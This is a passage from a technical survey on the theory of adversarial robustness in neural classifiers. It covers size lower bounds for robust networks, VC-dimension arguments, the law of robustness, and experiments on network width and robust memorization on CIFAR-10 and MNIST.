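Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gave three reasons why current methods might fail to produce a robust classifier even though one exists. Learning it might require more examples, it might require more computation, or the classifier might have to be more complex than an ordinary one. Two constructions show that the third is possible.

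In the first, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each of $n$ coordinates independently equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49. If $n$ is 10,000, the sum of the coordinates, multiplied by $y$, has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of about 100, so the sign of the sum is the correct label about 97.7% of the time. Random noise of up to 1/2 in every coordinate lowers this only to about 97.3%. An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to 1/2 can shift the sum by 5,000 and reverse almost every prediction. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier has a robust test error bounded away from zero on this distribution. Among classifiers that add up a subset of the coordinates, using a larger subset improves clean accuracy but makes the attack easier.

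A robust classifier for this task undoes the perturbation by rounding each coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$ before adding them. Two ReLU units per coordinate can do the rounding, so the robust classifier is only slightly more complex than the linear one.

The second construction has a much larger gap. Let $g$ be a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of $n$ bits. Draw a string $z$ at random and set

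$$x=(\delta\, g(z),\, z),\qquad y=g(z),$$

where the perturbation radius $\delta$ is below 1/2. The first coordinate reveals the label, so a classifier that reads only this coordinate has a clean test error of zero. But an attacker can always set the first coordinate to 0. The classifier then has to compute $g(z)$ from the remaining coordinates. If $g$ is a random function, this is extremely hard, because the programs that run in less than exponential time are far too few to cover all $2^{2^n}$ possible functions. Nakkiran showed that every such program has a robust test error within $\exp(-\Omega(n))$ of 1/2, which is no better than guessing. A classifier with unlimited time can round the last $n$ coordinates to recover $z$, look up $g(z)$ in a table and make no errors.

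Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, made this example withstand larger perturbations by using an error-correcting code, which lets a decoder recover a message even if some bits have changed. Each input starts with a bit that gives the class. The rest of the input encodes $z$ and a second bit together, where the second bit is $g(z)$ in one class and its opposite in the other. If an attacker destroys the first bit, the classifier must compute $g(z)$. Because of the code, a classifier with unlimited time is still correct after an attacker changes a constant fraction of the bits.

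The two classes in Nakkiran's second construction are well separated, although Li and colleagues count the result among those that ignore class separation. Two inputs with different labels contain different strings $z$, so their ℓ∞ distance is at least 1. The hyperplane $x_1=\delta/2$ also divides the classes. The argument bounds running time rather than network size, so it does not cover networks with real weights of unlimited precision, which could store the whole table of $g$ in the digits of a single weight. Li and colleagues used the VC dimension to prove a size bound that covers these networks too.

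### Separation without further structure

Let $A$ and $B$ be two classes in the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ with separation $2\varepsilon$, and let the perturbation radius be $\delta=\rho\varepsilon$. The function $f^*$, which compares the distances to the two classes, classifies all such data robustly. It also leaves room for error. If $x'$ lies within $\rho\varepsilon$ of $A$, then

$$f^*(x')=1-\frac{2\,d(x',A)}{d(x',A)+d(x',B)}\;\ge\;1-\frac{2\rho\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}=1-\rho,$$

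because the two distances always add up to at least $2\varepsilon$. Near $B$ the function is at most $-(1-\rho)$. A network that approximates $f^*$ with an error below $1-\rho$ therefore has the correct sign at every allowed perturbation.

Since $f^*$ changes by at most $1/\varepsilon$ per unit of distance, a network can interpolate between its values on a grid whose spacing is of order $(1-\rho)\varepsilon$. Li and colleagues show that

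$$\tilde O\big(((1-\rho)\varepsilon)^{-d}\big)$$

parameters are enough for a robust test error of zero, whatever the two classes look like. For $2\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\rho=1/2$ this is $20^d$ with constants ignored, or about $2\times10^{14}$ in 11 dimensions.

Without further assumptions, an exponential size is also necessary, but as with the arbitrarily labelled corners of the cube, the reason has nothing to do with attacks. A grid with spacing $2\varepsilon$ has roughly $(1/2\varepsilon)^d$ vertices, and every labelling of them gives separated classes. If networks with $M$ parameters can classify all separated classes without error, their VC dimension must be at least the number of vertices, which gives

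$$M=\Omega\Big((2\varepsilon)^{-d/2}\,\big(d\log\tfrac{1}{2\varepsilon}\big)^{-1/2}\Big).$$

The bound also applies to clean classification, so it doesn't show that robust classification needs a larger network. Li and colleagues therefore turned to data with more structure, starting with the simplest case, in which a hyperplane separates the classes.

### The grid distribution

Their main theorem applies for every small $\varepsilon$ and every robustness ratio $\rho$ between 0 and 1. In each dimension there are two classes in the unit cube with separation at least $2\varepsilon$, divided by a hyperplane, on which every ReLU network with fewer than order

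$$(2\varepsilon)^{-(d-1)/6}$$

parameters has a robust test error above a fixed constant. The theorem holds under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The proof below is for ℓ∞. For ℓ2, a set of well-spaced points in a ball replaces the grid.

Let $K=\lfloor 1/(2\varepsilon)\rfloor$, and consider the $K^{d-1}$ grid positions $p$ whose $d-1$ coordinates are all multiples of $1/K$ between $1/K$ and 1. A labelling $\phi$ assigns $+1$ or $-1$ to each position. Choose a height $h$ below the perturbation radius, and place one data point at each position, just above or just below the hyperplane on which the last coordinate is 1/2:

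$$x_p=\big(p,\;\tfrac12+h\,\phi(p)\big),\qquad y_p=\phi(p).$$

In three dimensions with $2\varepsilon=0.2$, for example, there are 25 positions on a square, and about 34 million ways to label them.

Clean classification is trivial because the label is +1 when the last coordinate is above 1/2 and -1 when it is below. A linear classifier can also learn this rule from examples. Li and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm brings the clean test error below $\beta$ using on the order of $d/\beta^2$ examples.

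The classes are separated even though all the points lie close to the hyperplane. Two data points with different labels have different grid positions, which differ by at least $1/K\ge2\varepsilon$ in some coordinate. A robust classifier therefore exists for every perturbation radius below $\varepsilon$.

An attacker can move $x_p$ vertically by $h$ to the point $(p,\tfrac12)$ on the hyperplane, where the last coordinate no longer indicates the label. A robust classifier must still return $\phi(p)$ there. The points $(p,\tfrac12)$ are the same for every labelling $\phi$, and only their required labels change. So if networks of a certain size can robustly classify the data for every $\phi$, they can label these $K^{d-1}$ points in every possible way, and their VC dimension is at least $K^{d-1}$.

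This is the core of the proof. The two remaining steps extend it to networks whose layouts differ across labellings, and to classifiers that make some errors.

### Different layouts and a share of errors

The usual bounds on the VC dimension apply to a fixed layout of units and connections with adjustable weights. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) that a ReLU network with $W$ parameters and $L$ layers has a VC dimension of $O(WL\log W)$. They also constructed networks whose VC dimension comes close to this bound.

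To apply such a bound, Li and colleagues embed all small networks in a single large one. A network with at most $M$ parameters fits inside a fully connected network with $M-1$ hidden layers of $M$ units each, if the unused weights are set to zero. This enveloping network has at most about $M^3$ parameters and can produce any labelling that a small network can.

Next, suppose that for every labelling, some network of size $M$ is robust on all but a share $\alpha$ of the data points. No single set of points need then receive every labelling, so the VC dimension is not immediately large. Write $n=K^{d-1}$ for the number of positions, and consider sets of $V=n/2$ positions together with correct labels. For one labelling $\phi$, the network is right on at least $(1-\alpha)n$ positions, which contain $\binom{(1-\alpha)n}{V}$ sets of this size. There are $2^n$ labellings, and each labelled set agrees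 with $2^{n-V}$ of them. The networks therefore produce at least $2^V\binom{(1-\alpha)n}{V}$ different labelled sets. Since there are only $\binom{n}{V}$ ways to choose the positions, some choice of $V$ positions receives at least

$$\frac{2^V\binom{(1-\alpha)n}{V}}{\binom{n}{V}}\;\ge\;\big(2(1-2\alpha)\big)^V$$

different labellings.

For $\alpha=0.1$ this is $1.6^V$. A family with VC dimension $v\le V$ can label $V$ points in at most $(eV/v)^v$ ways. If $v$ were $V/10$, this would be about $1.39^V$, which is too few. The enveloping network's VC dimension must therefore exceed $V/10=n/20$. That dimension is at most of the order of the square of the network's size, so $M^6$ must be at least of order $K^{d-1}$, which gives the exponent $(d-1)/6$.

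Networks below this size fail on more than 10% of the data points for at least one labelling. If all the points are equally likely, the robust test error is more than 10%. Li and colleagues also allow unequal probabilities, as long as each point has at least $\mu_0$ times the probability it would have if all points were equally likely. The error is then at least $0.1\mu_0$.

The figure of 10% comes from the way of counting. Li and Li count the labellings that each network output can serve, an approach that also works for larger errors. If a classifier may be wrong at up to $\alpha n$ positions, one pattern of outputs serves at most $2^{H(\alpha)n}$ labellings, where

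$$H(\alpha)=-\alpha\log_2\alpha-(1-\alpha)\log_2(1-\alpha).$$

The networks must produce at least $2^{(1-H(\alpha))n}$ patterns to cover all $2^n$ labellings. This number grows exponentially with $n$ for every $\alpha$ below 1/2, so small networks can have robust test error arbitrarily close to chance on these data.

### How large the bound is

The exponent of 1/6 is also lower than necessary. The enveloping network has only $M$ layers, so the bound of Bartlett and colleagues limits its VC dimension to order $M^4\log M$ instead of $M^6$. This raises the exponent to almost $(d-1)/4$.

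Leaving out the enveloping network improves the bound further. There are about $M^{O(M)}$ layouts with at most $M$ parameters, so one can bound the number of labellings for each layout separately and add the bounds. Summing over layouts adds only a term of order $M\log M$ to the logarithm of the total, whereas the VC dimension of a single layout can be of order $M^2$. The exponent becomes $(d-1)/2$. The table illustrates this for $2\varepsilon=0.2$ (so $K=5$), ignoring constants.

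| Dimension $d$ | Grid positions | Lower bound, exponent $(d-1)/6$ | Lower bound, exponent $(d-1)/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | $9.8\times10^6$ | 15 | 3,100 |
| 51 | $8.9\times10^{34}$ | $7\times10^5$ | $3\times10^{17}$ |
| 101 | $7.9\times10^{69}$ | $4\times10^{11}$ | $9\times10^{34}$ |

At $d=11$, the published bound rules out almost nothing, since a network that reads all 11 coordinates already has at least 11 weights. At $d=101$, the bound far exceeds the size of any image classifier discussed so far. This growth requires a small separation. If $2\varepsilon$ is above 1/2, then $K=1$ and the grid has only one position.

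The grid distribution also has the spread that a CGRO classifier needs. With $K=5$, at most $3^{d-1}$ of the $5^{d-1}$ positions lie within $2\varepsilon$ of a given training point. At $d=101$ this fraction is about $6.5\times10^{-23}$, so correcting a clean classifier near 50,000 training points has practically no effect on its robust test error, which is 100% for the hyperplane. On this distribution, a clean classifier needs two parameters, a CGRO classifier needs on the order of $Nd$, or about 5 million, and a robust classifier needs at least $4\times10^{11}$ for the hardest labellings. A larger network would not be enough by itself, because *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that robust learning can require exponentially many examples.

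### Curved boundaries and other models

Photographs of different classes are not linearly separable in pixel space, so Li and Li replaced linear separability with the weaker assumption from their upper bound, that some clean classifier of polynomial size exists. They proved that robust classification can still require exponentially many parameters for a distribution that satisfies this assumption.

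Their proof starts from a given clean classifier. A ReLU network with $m$ hidden units is linear on each of at most $2^m$ regions, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces. Li and Li choose one piece, pick points on it that are at least $2\delta$ apart, and place a data point just to one side of each. The clean classifier classifies all these data points correctly, but a robust classifier must again give arbitrary labels to fixed points on the boundary.

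This argument requires a flat piece with room for exponentially many points, which Li and Li assume exists. A network with polynomially many hidden units can have a boundary that zigzags along every coordinate and has no flat piece wider than $\delta$. The theorem still holds because it requires only one distribution, and the grid distribution qualifies, since a hyperplane is a clean classifier of polynomial size for it.

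The stronger claim also holds for many curved boundaries, because the argument does not depend on flatness. Around every point of a decision boundary there are points on both sides, so we can choose well-spaced points from the whole boundary. If each side fills at least a quarter of the cube, the boundary's projection along one of the coordinate axes has volume at least $3/(16d)$, and covering that projection takes exponentially many small cubes. So for every clean classifier of this kind, there are data that it classifies perfectly but on which a robust classifier must have exponential size.

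The argument also applies beyond ReLU networks, because it requires only that the VC dimension grow at most polynomially with network size. If a family of models with $M$ parameters has a VC dimension of at most order $M^a$, the same count gives a lower bound of order $K^{(d-1)/a}$ on $M$. Li and colleagues state the theorem for all such families. They mention networks with sigmoid units, for which Karpinski and Macintyre proved a polynomial bound, and networks whose units compute piecewise polynomials.

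Piecewise polynomial models qualify because of how their output depends on the parameters. For a fixed set of inputs, the parameter space divides into regions in which every unit stays on the same piece for each input, and within a region the output is a polynomial in the parameters. Known bounds on the number of these regions and on the number of sign patterns that polynomials can produce limit the number of labellings.

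*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) applies this method to transformers, which process an input as a sequence of parts and combine them using weights called attention. In the version it studies, each part attends only to the highest-ranked others, so the output is polynomial once the rankings and the ReLU patterns are fixed. For the usual smooth form of attention, *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026) adapts the method of Karpinski and Macintyre. Some condition on the VC dimension is necessary because the number of parameters alone does not limit which labelings a model can produce. For example, the functions $\sin(wx)$ have a single parameter $w$, but their signs can produce every possible labeling of arbitrarily many suitably chosen points.

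### Data on a low-dimensional manifold

The data need not fill all $d$ dimensions. Li and colleagues also consider data on a $k$-dimensional manifold inside the unit cube, a possibly curved surface that looks like $k$-dimensional space around each of its points. Under the ℓ∞ norm, they construct a network with a robust test error of zero and

$$\tilde O\Big(\big((1-\rho)\varepsilon/\sqrt d\big)^{-\tilde k}\Big),\qquad \tilde k=O(k\log d),$$

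parameters. The construction covers the manifold with small patches, projects each patch into $\tilde k$ dimensions while nearly preserving distances, and approximates $f^*$ there. The patches must also fit together through simple piecewise polynomials.

This theorem restricts the attacker to perturbed images that lie on the manifold, whereas the attacks in experiments can change the pixels in any direction within the ball.

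A simpler network removes this restriction. It stores data points chosen from both classes so that every data point lies within some distance $\eta<2(1-\rho)\varepsilon$ of a stored point of its own class, and it classifies an input by the nearest stored point. After any perturbation of size at most $\rho\varepsilon$, the input is within $\rho\varepsilon+\eta$ of a stored point of its own class and at least $2\varepsilon-\rho\varepsilon$ from every point of the other class. The first distance is smaller, so the network classifies the perturbed input correctly. Computing each ℓ∞ distance takes $O(d)$ parameters, so the total is $O(d)$ times the number of stored points. For a manifold of moderate volume and curvature, that number grows roughly as $\eta^{-k}$.

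Li and colleagues also give a lower bound of order

$$\big(2\varepsilon\sqrt{d/k}\big)^{-k/2}.$$

The result holds for every compact manifold with non-negative Ricci curvature, a condition that limits how fast volume grows with distance. The factor $\sqrt d$ appears because the proof uses points that are $2\varepsilon\sqrt d$ apart in Euclidean distance, which ensures they are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart in ℓ∞ distance.

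The bound grows exponentially with $k$ only if $2\varepsilon$ is well below $\sqrt{k/d}$. If we ignore the constants and the volume of the manifold, then for $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$ the bound is about 3,100 parameters when $2\varepsilon=0.02$. When $2\varepsilon=0.2$, it is 1/32, which doesn't restrict the network's size.

The proof also uses no perturbations, only a count of the ways in which networks must label the chosen data points. Clean classification of these data therefore requires as many parameters as robust classification, so there is no size gap, as with separated classes in general.

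A gap does exist on some manifolds. If the grid distribution lies on a $k$-dimensional face of the cube, a hyperplane still classifies the clean data, and the attacks can stay on the face. By the earlier proof, robustness then requires at least order $K^{(k-1)/6}$ parameters.

### Hard and easy labellings

The grid theorem shows only that, for a given dimension, separation and robustness ratio, there is a labelling on which every small network fails. The data also depend on the attack, because the points' height above the hyperplane must be less than the perturbation radius. This is why the lower bound stays the same however small the radius is. The theorem implies nothing about data chosen without regard to the attack, about most distributions, or about any particular natural distribution.

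Small networks produce too few patterns on the grid to fit more than a tiny fraction of its $2^n$ labellings, so almost all labellings need large networks. But almost all labellings look like random coin flips, and many regular ones need only small networks. Suppose that $K=5$ and the label is $+1$ exactly when the first coordinate is 0.6 or more. A threshold at 0.5 on that coordinate is then robust at every radius below 0.1 and needs only two parameters.

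Even a labelling that changes at every step along the grid may need few parameters. In a chessboard labelling, for example, the label depends on whether the sum of the grid indices is even or odd. A network can round each of the first $d-1$ coordinates to the nearest grid value with a few ReLU units, add up the indices and pass the sum through a zigzag function that alternates between $+1$ and $-1$. At $d=101$ this takes a few thousand parameters, although the robust decision boundary winds between all $7.9\times10^{69}$ positions. A labelling needs many parameters because it has no short description, not merely because its boundary is complicated.

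Nakkiran similarly thought the random function $g$ unlikely to appear in nature, and suggested a function that is hard only for networks of a certain size as a more realistic choice. Degwekar and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt that hard tasks arise naturally. They proved that if an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn, one can use the task to build cryptography, and they would find it very surprising if natural images allowed this. The proof does not apply to the size gap, where no efficient robust classifier exists.

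Under other assumptions about the data, far fewer parameters are enough. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) considers smooth target functions and small perturbation radii. If the smoothness, roughly the number of bounded derivatives, grows in proportion to $d$, the number of parameters sufficient for good robust generalization no longer depends on $d$. This is because approximating a function with $s$ bounded derivatives to error $\eta$ takes on the order of $\eta^{-d/s}$ parameters, apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on $d$ and $s$. A hard labelling of the grid does not meet the smoothness assumption, because a function that changes sign between neighbouring positions has very large higher derivatives.

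According to *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025), robust test accuracy has an upper limit, which may be low, if memorizing the training set robustly is much harder than memorizing it without robustness.

Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, prove a requirement that applies to a whole class of distributions rather than one specially chosen distribution. They assume isoperimetry, meaning that any function that changes slowly with its input is nearly constant on most of the data. Uniformly distributed points on a high-dimensional sphere have this property. They measure robustness by the average distance from a data point to the decision boundary. If the data are noisy and a classifier from a family with $P$ parameters fits the training set better than the noise allows, this average distance is at most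 order $\sqrt{P/(Nd)}$, as long as this bound is not below order $1/\sqrt d$. To keep the distance from shrinking as the problem grows, $P$ must be of order $Nd$.

This is the same order as the upper bound for robust memorization, and it is polynomial in $d$. But it is only a necessary condition, and a large average distance to the boundary does not guarantee that few points lie close to it. Whether $Nd$ parameters are enough for high robust test accuracy on such data remains open.

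## The case that the size gap explains the outcome of adversarial training

If no network of practical size is robust on new images, no training algorithm can find one. Li and colleagues conjecture that this limit, rather than a flaw in existing algorithms, explains why real image classifiers are not robust on new images.

The conjecture is partly a reply to Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues, who observed in 2020 that the classes in real image datasets tend to be separated by much more than the perturbation radius. A robust classifier therefore exists, and they blamed existing algorithms for failing to find it. Li and colleagues agree that the classes are separated but argue that the robust classifier may be too complex for networks of practical size.

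### The ordering of sizes

Li and Li (2023), in *Towards Understanding Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, an earlier version of their paper, put the three kinds of classifier in order of size:

$$\underbrace{\text{poly}(d)}_{\text{clean}}\;\lesssim\;\underbrace{\text{poly}(d)+\tilde O(Nd)}_{\text{CGRO}}\;\ll\;\underbrace{\exp(\Omega(d))}_{\text{robust}}$$

They write that the high cost of robustness "may lead" adversarial training to a CGRO classifier.

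Suppose a network is large enough to represent a CGRO classifier but too small to represent a robust one. Its robust test error is then high for every setting of its parameters. If training achieves low clean test error and low robust training error, the result is by definition a CGRO classifier, regardless of the training algorithm.

This inference is valid, but it requires the exponential lower bound to hold for real images, not only for specially constructed distributions. It also assumes low clean test error, because the size ordering does not explain why training would produce a CGRO classifier rather than a pure robust memorizer, whose clean accuracy may be near chance.

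### Experiments on network width

Mądry and colleagues had already argued that robustness requires a larger network. They illustrate this with two sets of points in the plane that a straight line can separate. If a square of allowed perturbations surrounds each point, the line cuts through some of the squares, so a boundary that avoids them all has to bend. A network that cannot represent such a boundary will have a high loss under attack, however well the training works.

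Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST with a perturbation radius of 0.3. Their smallest convolutional network had layers of 2 and 4 filters, followed by 64 hidden units, and they repeatedly doubled these numbers. After adversarial training, the small networks assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a small network has to give up clean accuracy to gain any robustness. Larger networks had lower loss on the adversarial training examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had reported a similar trend, with some exceptions under iterative attacks.

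The illustration and the measured loss both concern training points. They support the claim that robust memorization requires a larger network than clean classification, but not the claim that robustness on new points requires a much larger network than robust memorization does.

Li and Li ran a similar experiment and also recorded robust test accuracy. For CIFAR-10, they trained a 34-layer Wide ResNet for 200 epochs at a radius of 8/255, with one, two, five and ten times the basic width. For MNIST, they started with a small convolutional network with 1 and 2 filters and 32 hidden units, and multiplied these numbers by up to 16. The last column is the difference between robust training and robust test accuracy.

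| Dataset | Width | Clean test accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Robust generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 4 and 8 | 11.35% | 11.35% | 11.70% | 0.35 points |
| MNIST | 12 | 95.06% | 77.96% | 99.30% | 21.34 points |
| MNIST | 16 | 94.85% | 83.43% | 99.50% | 16.07 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 82.56% | 43.39% | 64.19% | 20.80 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 84.92% | 43.74% | 79.82% | 36.08 points |
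| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 85.83% | 46.25% | 97.37% | 51.12 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 86.05% | 50.08% | 99.57% | 49.49 points |

The CIFAR-10 results fit the first part of the ordering well. The narrowest network classifies most clean test images correctly, but under attack it classifies only 64% of its training images correctly. Widening the network raises robust training accuracy by 35 points but clean test accuracy by only 3.5 points.

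On CIFAR-10, the robust generalization gap more than doubles between widths 1 and 5, because robust training accuracy rises much faster than robust test accuracy. The gap then shrinks by only 1.6 points. Li and Li, however, describe it as large at first and then gradually decreasing.

This experiment cannot test the second part of the ordering. The widest network has about 46 million parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as the narrowest, but this is tiny compared with a number exponential in 3,072. Over that range, robust test accuracy rises by 6.7 points. One would expect such slow growth if robustness required a vastly larger network. But all four networks learned from the same training images, so a shortage of data could also have kept robust test accuracy low at every width. A training procedure that settles on the wrong network could have had the same effect.

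The narrowest network's accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the worst case in the theorems, where small networks do little better than guess under attack on the hardest labellings of the grid distribution. Guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10%, but this network reaches 43% with about half a million parameters. If robustness on CIFAR-10 does require exponential size, the requirement must come from the images that this network gets wrong.

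The figure of 11.35% on MNIST is the share of ones among the test digits, so the small networks evidently classify every digit as a one. Li and Li consider this collapse consistent with their theorems, but size may not be the only cause. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) places the jump in the results of Mądry and colleagues at around 200,000 parameters, in a network with 8 and 16 filters and 256 hidden units. Li and Li's network of width 8 has the same numbers of filters and hidden units but still collapsed, so the details of training may matter too.

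### Evidence that networks memorize robustly

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, distinguished what a network can represent from what it can learn through training. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and adversarially trained a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the basic width, using a perturbation radius of 8/255. A network can fit random labels only by memorizing them, because they are unrelated to the images.

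Standard adversarial training with PGD failed to fit the random labels. A variant called TRADES succeeded with the same network. For each training example, it minimizes

$$\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)+\beta\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_p\le\delta}D\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i')\big),$$

where $D$ measures how much the predicted class probabilities change under attack, and $\beta$ was 6. This network classified 99.8% of the training images "correctly", that is, according to their random labels, and 99.6% under attack. On test images it had 9.8% clean and 0.2% robust accuracy.

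Standard adversarial training also failed to fit the random labels with two larger networks, one of them with 70 layers and sixteen times the basic width, so the failure was not due to a lack of capacity. Dong and colleagues trace it to unstable gradients. A small change in the parameters can change which perturbation is worst, so the gradient of the loss under attack can jump. TRADES avoids this early in training because the loss on clean images dominates then. When Dong and colleagues started with the clean loss and gradually shifted to the loss under attack, standard adversarial training fitted the random labels too. The collapse of small networks on MNIST could likewise be at least partly a failure of training.

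The experiment confirms that a network of practical size can robustly memorize 50,000 arbitrary labels, but it is less clear whether the network fits true labels in the same way. With random cropping and flipping of the images and a penalty on large weights, TRADES still reached 97.3% robust training accuracy on true labels but only 69.6% on random ones. True labels are evidently easier to fit, which suggests that the network also uses regularities shared by many images.

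Dong and colleagues attribute the late decline in robust test accuracy to memorization. They argue that the standard labels assign full confidence even to perturbed images near the decision boundary, and that memorizing such labels does harm. They added a penalty that keeps each prediction close to a running average of earlier ones. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.8% to 49.6% at the last checkpoint and from 47.7% to 50.6% at the best checkpoint. The network's size stayed the same, so size cannot account for the part of the shortfall that the penalty removed.

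Li and Li checked whether trained networks resemble their construction, which overrides a clean classifier inside a ball around each training point. They measured the steepest gradient of the loss and the largest increase in the loss within various distances of an image. Near training images, the loss was flat up to the radius used in training and rose sharply beyond it. During training, the steepest gradient within that radius decreased on training images but increased on CIFAR-10 test images.

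The results for training images alone would also fit a classifier that is robust everywhere, since training does not require robustness beyond the radius. The contrast with test images is more informative because it shows that some of the flatness is specific to the training images, as the construction predicts. However, the CIFAR-10 network trained for only 15 epochs, compared with 200 in the width experiment, so it may not have reached nearly perfect robust training accuracy.

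Li and Li also prove an upper bound on the difference between robust test loss and robust training loss. The bound is of order $N^{-1/(d+2)}$ times the steepest gradient of the loss within the perturbation radius, averaged over the data distribution. For CIFAR-10, $N^{-1/(d+2)}$ is about 0.996, so the number of training images barely affects the bound. The bound allows a large gap when the loss is steep around test images, but the actual gap may still be small.

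Other theorems explain why training can reach low robust training loss. In 2019, Ruiqi Gao and colleagues proved that adversarial training does so if the network is wide enough, but their proof required a width exponential in $d$. In 2020, Yi Zhang and colleagues reduced this to a polynomial width for two-layer ReLU networks and separated data. In both proofs, the parameters stay close to their random starting values. These results make robust memorization a plausible outcome of training, but they do not bound the error on new points.

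### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke also argue that robustness takes large networks, though their requirement is polynomial. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the greatest rate at which a function's output changes with the Euclidean distance between inputs. They assume isoperimetry and noisy labels, and consider functions with $P$ parameters of at most polynomial size. With high probability, every such function that fits the training labels better than the noise allows, by a fixed amount, satisfies

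$$L\ge\tilde\Omega\big(\sqrt{Nd/P}\big).$$

With about $N$ parameters, $L$ is at least of order $\sqrt d$, apart from logarithms. A constant $L$ requires about $Nd$ parameters.

The proof is simplest for random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. Take a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$. Isoperimetry makes it nearly constant on most of the data, so it cannot be near $+1$ on a large share of the data and near $-1$ on another large share. At least one of the two shares is below about $e^{-d/L^2}$. Both labels are common in the training set, so the chance that this function fits all $N$ labels is at most about $e^{-Nd/L^2}$. A family with $P$ parameters behaves like roughly $e^P$ separate functions, and the chance that any of them fits is at most about

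$$e^{P-Nd/L^2}.$$

This is negligible unless $L^2$ is at least of order $Nd/P$. The requirement is nearly tight, because a sum of smooth bumps, one on each training point, fits the labels with a constant $L$ and $N(d+1)$ parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real networks in a discussion they call highly speculative. For $d$ they use an effective dimension, the number of dimensions in which the data vary, instead of the number of pixels. For MNIST they assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150, so $Nd$ is between $10^6$ and $10^7$. The robust networks of Mądry and colleagues had between $2\times10^5$ and $3\times10^6$ parameters. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that good robust networks need at least $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$.

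The ImageNet estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension, which Bubeck and Sellke take to be around 2,000. They also cite a measurement of about 40. With 14 million images, that would lower the requirement to about $6\times10^8$ parameters, which networks of the time already had. Bubeck and Sellke caution that such measurements may not give the dimension relevant to the law.

Isoperimetry also matters, because about $N$ parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on general distributions, according to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). The lower bound on $L$ for arbitrary distributions, which More and colleagues cite, is of order $N^{1/d}$. For CIFAR-10 this is about 1.004, ignoring constants, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

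Another difficulty is that the law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant, while adversarial training experiments measure robust test error. A small Lipschitz constant guarantees robustness if predictions are also confident, but a large one does not rule it out. For example, making a robust classifier's output rise more steeply from $-1$ to $+1$ at the decision boundary raises $L$ without changing any predictions. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between these quantities an open problem.

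More and colleagues address it for squared loss. Let $\hat R_0$ be the clean training loss and $v$ the variance of the label noise. A perturbation of size $\delta$ changes the output by at most $L\delta$, so the robust training loss is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+L\delta)^2$. The robust test loss is at least $v$, since no function can predict the noise. Therefore

$$\text{robust test loss}-\text{robust training loss}\;\ge\;v-\big(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+L\delta\big)^2.$$

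If $v=0.04$, $\hat R_0=0.01$ and $L\delta=0.05$, the gap is at least 0.0175. But with $\delta=0$ the same formula guarantees a gap of 0.03. The guaranteed gap comes from fitting noise, which hurts clean predictions too, so the argument doesn't explain why networks generalize well on clean images and poorly under attack.

The law gives only limited support to the conjecture of Li and colleagues. It implies that small networks cannot fit noisy data smoothly, and it suggests why width helps. But researchers already train some networks with more than $Nd$ parameters for CIFAR-10. If that were enough for robustness on new images, size would no longer be the obstacle for those networks.

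### Which function training selects

A theorem about representation complexity shows which functions a network can compute. If a robust network of the available size exists, the theorem does not show whether training will produce it. Li and Li recognize this limitation and analyse training separately, on synthetic data.

*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* connects expressive power to the networks that training selects. It covers networks with two layers and parameters between $-1$ and $1$ that exactly minimize the ordinary training loss, without attacks. The result on robustness has two conditions. Some network of width $W_0$ must classify every training point with a margin of at least $c_0$, where the margin is the output multiplied by the true label. It must also be possible to add one perturbed copy of each training point so that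 no network of width $W_0$ has an average margin above $c_1$ on the enlarged set. If $c_1$ is much smaller than $c_0$, then with high probability every minimizer of width greater than $W_0$ has a robust test accuracy of at most

$$1-\Omega\Big(\frac{c_0}{dW_0}-\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{N}}\Big),$$

where this simplified form leaves out the terms in $c_1$ and the dependence on the failure probability.

Intuitively, minimizing the ordinary loss favours simple features that fit the data easily over complex features that would survive an attack. The shortfall that the theorem guarantees is small in many cases. Under these restrictions, a ReLU network of width $W_0$ can produce a maximum output of order $dW_0$, so $c_0/(dW_0)$ is roughly the margin as a fraction of that maximum. At the dimensions of CIFAR-10, this fraction must exceed about 1% for the bound to restrict anything, even with favourable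 hidden constants. The theorem also does not cover adversarial training, which includes the perturbed copies in its objective.

Another result in the same paper shows that minimizing the training loss can select an inaccurate network even when an accurate one of the same width exists. For some distributions, a network of a certain width has a clean accuracy of at least 99%, but every network of that width that minimizes the training loss has an accuracy of at most 60%, even with plenty of data. The data contain a few outliers, and a network of that width can fit them only by getting many ordinary points wrong. With enough data and a much wider network, every minimizer comes close to the best possible accuracy.

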